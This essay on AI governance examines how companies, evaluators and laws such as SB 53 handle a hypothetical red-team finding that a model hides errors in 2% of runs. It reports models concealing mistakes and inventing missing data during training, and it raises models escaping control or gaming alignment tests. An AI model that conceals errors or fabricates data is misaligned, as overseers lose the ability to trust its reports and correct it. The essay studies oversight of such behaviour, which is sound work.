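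OpenAI's 2025 revision also stopped tracking persuasion, one of the four risks in its first framework. The topic returned in *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. The EU's code of practice lists harmful manipulation among the risks that AI developers must assess, so OpenAI probably restored the topic because of the law. It still calls its approach to this risk exploratory.

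If the hypothetical company had set a limit of 1% months earlier, its managers would have to change the limit openly or dispute the measurement, because even the low end of the red team's confidence interval is above 1%. OpenAI's governance framework contains no such limit. Its middle tier for loss of control describes a model that can "reliably evade detection", which probably wouldn't cover one that hides errors in 2% of runs. OpenAI also describes deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold as "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", which leaves room for both good sense and wishful thinking.

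### Making the developer prove that a model is safe

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The system's developer has to make this argument, which reverses the burden of proof that Challenger's engineers faced.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" because it doubted they could yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. By November, OpenAI had introduced them and required a review before a model moved from research to use by staff, and again before release.

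Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a similar structure. It argues for eight claims, including that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that known misalignment would cause little expected harm. Small doubts add up when a conclusion depends on several claims. If five independent claims are each 95% likely to be true, there is only a 77% chance that all five are. Anthropic's argument is less fragile than that, because some of its claims concern how the company would limit the harm if others proved false.

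Reversing the burden of proof also changes who has a reason to pay for good tests. Suppose the company may launch only after showing that the model hides errors in fewer than 0.5% of runs. Its engineers retrain the model and lower the rate to 0.2%, but they don't know the true rate. The table shows two tests that a model with a rate of 0.5% would pass less than 5% of the time.

| Number of runs | Most hidden errors allowed | Chance that the improved model passes |
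|---|---|---|
| 600 | 0 | 30% |
| 5,000 | 16 | 97% |

The small test would usually block a model that should pass, so the managers would want the larger one. If the red team instead had to prove the model was dangerous, the managers would gain from keeping the test small. But the company would have to record every attempt, because a model with a rate of 0.5% has about a 5% chance of passing each time, and so about a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts.

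The main criticism of safety cases is that their authors know which conclusion they are supposed to reach. The engineer Nancy Leveson argued in 2011 that this invites confirmation bias. Greenwell and colleagues (2006) found faulty reasoning in all three safety arguments they examined.

In 2006, a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and had missed serious fire hazards. Many of the people involved had assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" after decades of flying, so they treated the safety case as a formality. It failed mainly because of that assumption, although the contractor also had a commercial interest in finishing the job.

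Leveson's remedy was to have engineers look for ways the system could be unsafe. An AI company could likewise pay a second team to look for flaws in the safety case, and have someone outside the product's management judge between the two teams. But the judge may have little evidence to rely on. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system would try to escape human control, and that training may only have taught models to do well on alignment tests.

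A safety case would help most with the 2% report if the company had to answer the finding in writing. An author who wants to launch could still write that the hidden errors were harmless, so the reviewer would need the 20 transcripts as well as the author's description of them.

### Outsiders who receive the warning

Aviation has the best-documented system for getting warnings past organisations they might embarrass. In December 1974, an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. Their airline warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach the crew that crashed.

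The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a national reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could punish them. In 1976 NASA, which had no power over their licences, began collecting the reports instead, and the programme became the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA staff remove names and other identifying details from the reports. The FAA generally doesn't fine or suspend people for an unintentional violation if they report it within ten days and it involved no crime or accident.

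NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System has received more than two million reports, which is good evidence that people will report problems to an organization they trust. It is harder to show that the reports prevented crashes, because aircraft, training and air traffic control also improved. NASA can alert the FAA or a manufacturer but can't make them act. It also can't calculate how common a problem is from voluntary reports.

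The AI Incident Database, a public collection, relies largely on news coverage, so a fault in an unreleased model would be unlikely to appear in it. Outside evaluators can see such models, but the companies set the terms. METR (2025) removed a passage from a review at OpenAI's request because it referred to a confidential draft. The passage concerned how OpenAI had responded to METR's recommendation for clearer risk thresholds, and removing it did not change METR's conclusions. In June 2026, OpenAI's communications and legal staff still had to approve what METR (2026) published about GPT-5.6 Sol.

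Anthropic had the right to veto an October review of its *Risk Report*. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses this and states that Anthropic made no redactions. That is reassuring, but a veto could also lead reviewers to soften a report before the company sees it, which a count of redactions wouldn't reveal.

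Later agreements give evaluators more freedom. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that Anthropic was giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, and said that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact confidential information, but METR could disclose the redactions and say whether they affected its findings. METR published its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other AI developers. That concern is legitimate, but readers now have to trust METR's judgment instead of Anthropic's.

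OpenAI's new agreements have other limits. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, takes no payment from OpenAI and keeps editorial control of its report, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. But OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access and may ask for redactions. Under Apollo's terms, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI can't request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues they fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised.

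Transluce is not allowed to publish results about models that only OpenAI's staff can use. If its evaluators had found the 2% problem a week before launch, they could have told OpenAI and a board committee, but not the public. The committee would receive the full findings, so it could still stop managers from burying the report if it were willing to overrule them.

Any OpenAI employee may now flag an incident for the company's safety and alignment teams to review. OpenAI intends to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Employees who disagree with a decision not to publish can appeal to senior leaders. OpenAI announced this process in September 2026, when it disclosed six incidents. One was very like the hypothetical. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that models tried to conceal mistakes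 and invent missing data during the training of GPT-5.6 Sol.

A week has only five business days, so even a simple case could become public after the launch. The senior leaders who hear the appeals are also responsible for the company's commercial success, so this procedure gives a dissenting employee less independence than NASA gives a pilot.

### Legal duties and protection for employees

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 1, 2026. Its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to the website TensorFeed. These companies must publish a safety framework and follow it. If they change it substantially, they have 30 days to publish the new version and their reasons. The law therefore makes a company's own thresholds legally binding. It also gives the company a reason to write vague ones, because a threshold that depends on "holistic judgment"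 is hard to violate.

Developers generally have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. A model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls counts as a critical incident only if it shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The red team's report would probably meet neither condition. OpenAI's governance framework also gives OpenAI the initial decision on whether an incident is reportable.

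SB 53 forbids companies from punishing employees responsible for safety risks who report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or a violation of the law, to the authorities or to suitable managers. It might not protect a red-team member whose only concern is that customers will get bad answers. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to the person who made the report. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for a company subject to the heaviest duties.

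New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. It will require developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours. The act has no whistleblower section, but the state's general labour law protects employees who report substantial dangers to public health or safety.

Under the EU AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents, but only those involving actual harm, such as a death or major damage to property. The 2% finding would therefore not qualify before launch. The code of practice may be more useful, because developers who have signed it must send regulators a report on each new model, normally by the time they release it, explaining why they consider its risks acceptable. The finding would belong in that report if it bore on a serious risk such as loss of control. The European Commission has had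 the power to fine these developers since August 2026, and the EU's general whistleblower protections have covered breaches of the act since the same month.

These laws are too new to show whether they change companies' decisions. Older evidence on corporate fraud suggests that protection alone may not bring many employees forward, and SB 53 offers them no financial reward. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, where they could often claim a share of the money that the government recovered, but only 14% in other industries. Of the employees whose names became known, 82% said they had lost their job, left under pressure or had their duties significantly changed.

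### Who could still dismiss the 2% report?

The table compares some existing arrangements with two that a company could adopt.

| Rule | Who may dismiss the report | What they must write down | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's frameworks | Company leaders, even against their safety group's advice | Why they accept the remaining risk, and what would undermine that reasoning | A board committee oversees the decision |
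| Possible launch limit of 1% in a published framework | Nobody, unless leaders change the limit | The new limit and the reason for it | The public, within 30 days under SB 53 |
| Possible safety case with an independent judge | The judge | Every test run, and an answer to the finding | The judge, the red team and the board |
| Transluce's pilot | Company leaders | No public reply is required | Transluce and a board committee, before any public report |
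| Internal channel under SB 53 | Company leaders | Updates for the employee on the investigation | Senior officers and directors, every quarter |

In most of these arrangements, company leaders can still launch the model. Outside evaluators and whistleblowers make it more visible when leaders dismiss a warning, but only the launch limit and the independent judge take the decision away from the people who would lose by a delay. Even these could fail if the leaders can rewrite the limit or replace the judge. The Gujarat experiment suggests having a third party assign and pay the evaluators, a safeguard the AI agreements lack. OpenAI has endorsed two California bills on independent safety assessments and standards for AI auditors.

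### What binding rules would cost

Rules that make warnings hard to dismiss also give power to people who are wrong. Suppose 20 reviewers examine each model and any one of them can stop a launch. Each has a 2% chance of objecting to a sound model and a 10% chance of objecting to a seriously flawed one. If their decisions are independent, they will stop 33% of sound launches and 88% of flawed ones. Requiring two objections would reduce those figures to 6% and 61%.

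A company could compromise by letting one objection cause a short delay, after which an independent panel decides. In the hypothetical, a few days might be enough to repeat the test with 5,000 runs. The delay would cost the company sales, and its users would wait longer for any improvements in the new model, including to safety. Companies that follow such a rule could also lose business to those that don't, which is one argument for imposing the rule by law.

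Documentation requirements also have drawbacks. Haddon-Cave complained of long safety cases that nobody used, and recommended short ones written by the people who operate the system. Staff who expect a regulator or a court to read their notes may also add pages of routine evidence while leaving out their doubts. The FAA reduces this problem by giving up some of its power to punish, but a company that hid a known danger is a poor candidate for the same leniency. AI regulators could instead protect engineers who promptly report mistakes and penalize managers who conceal those reports.
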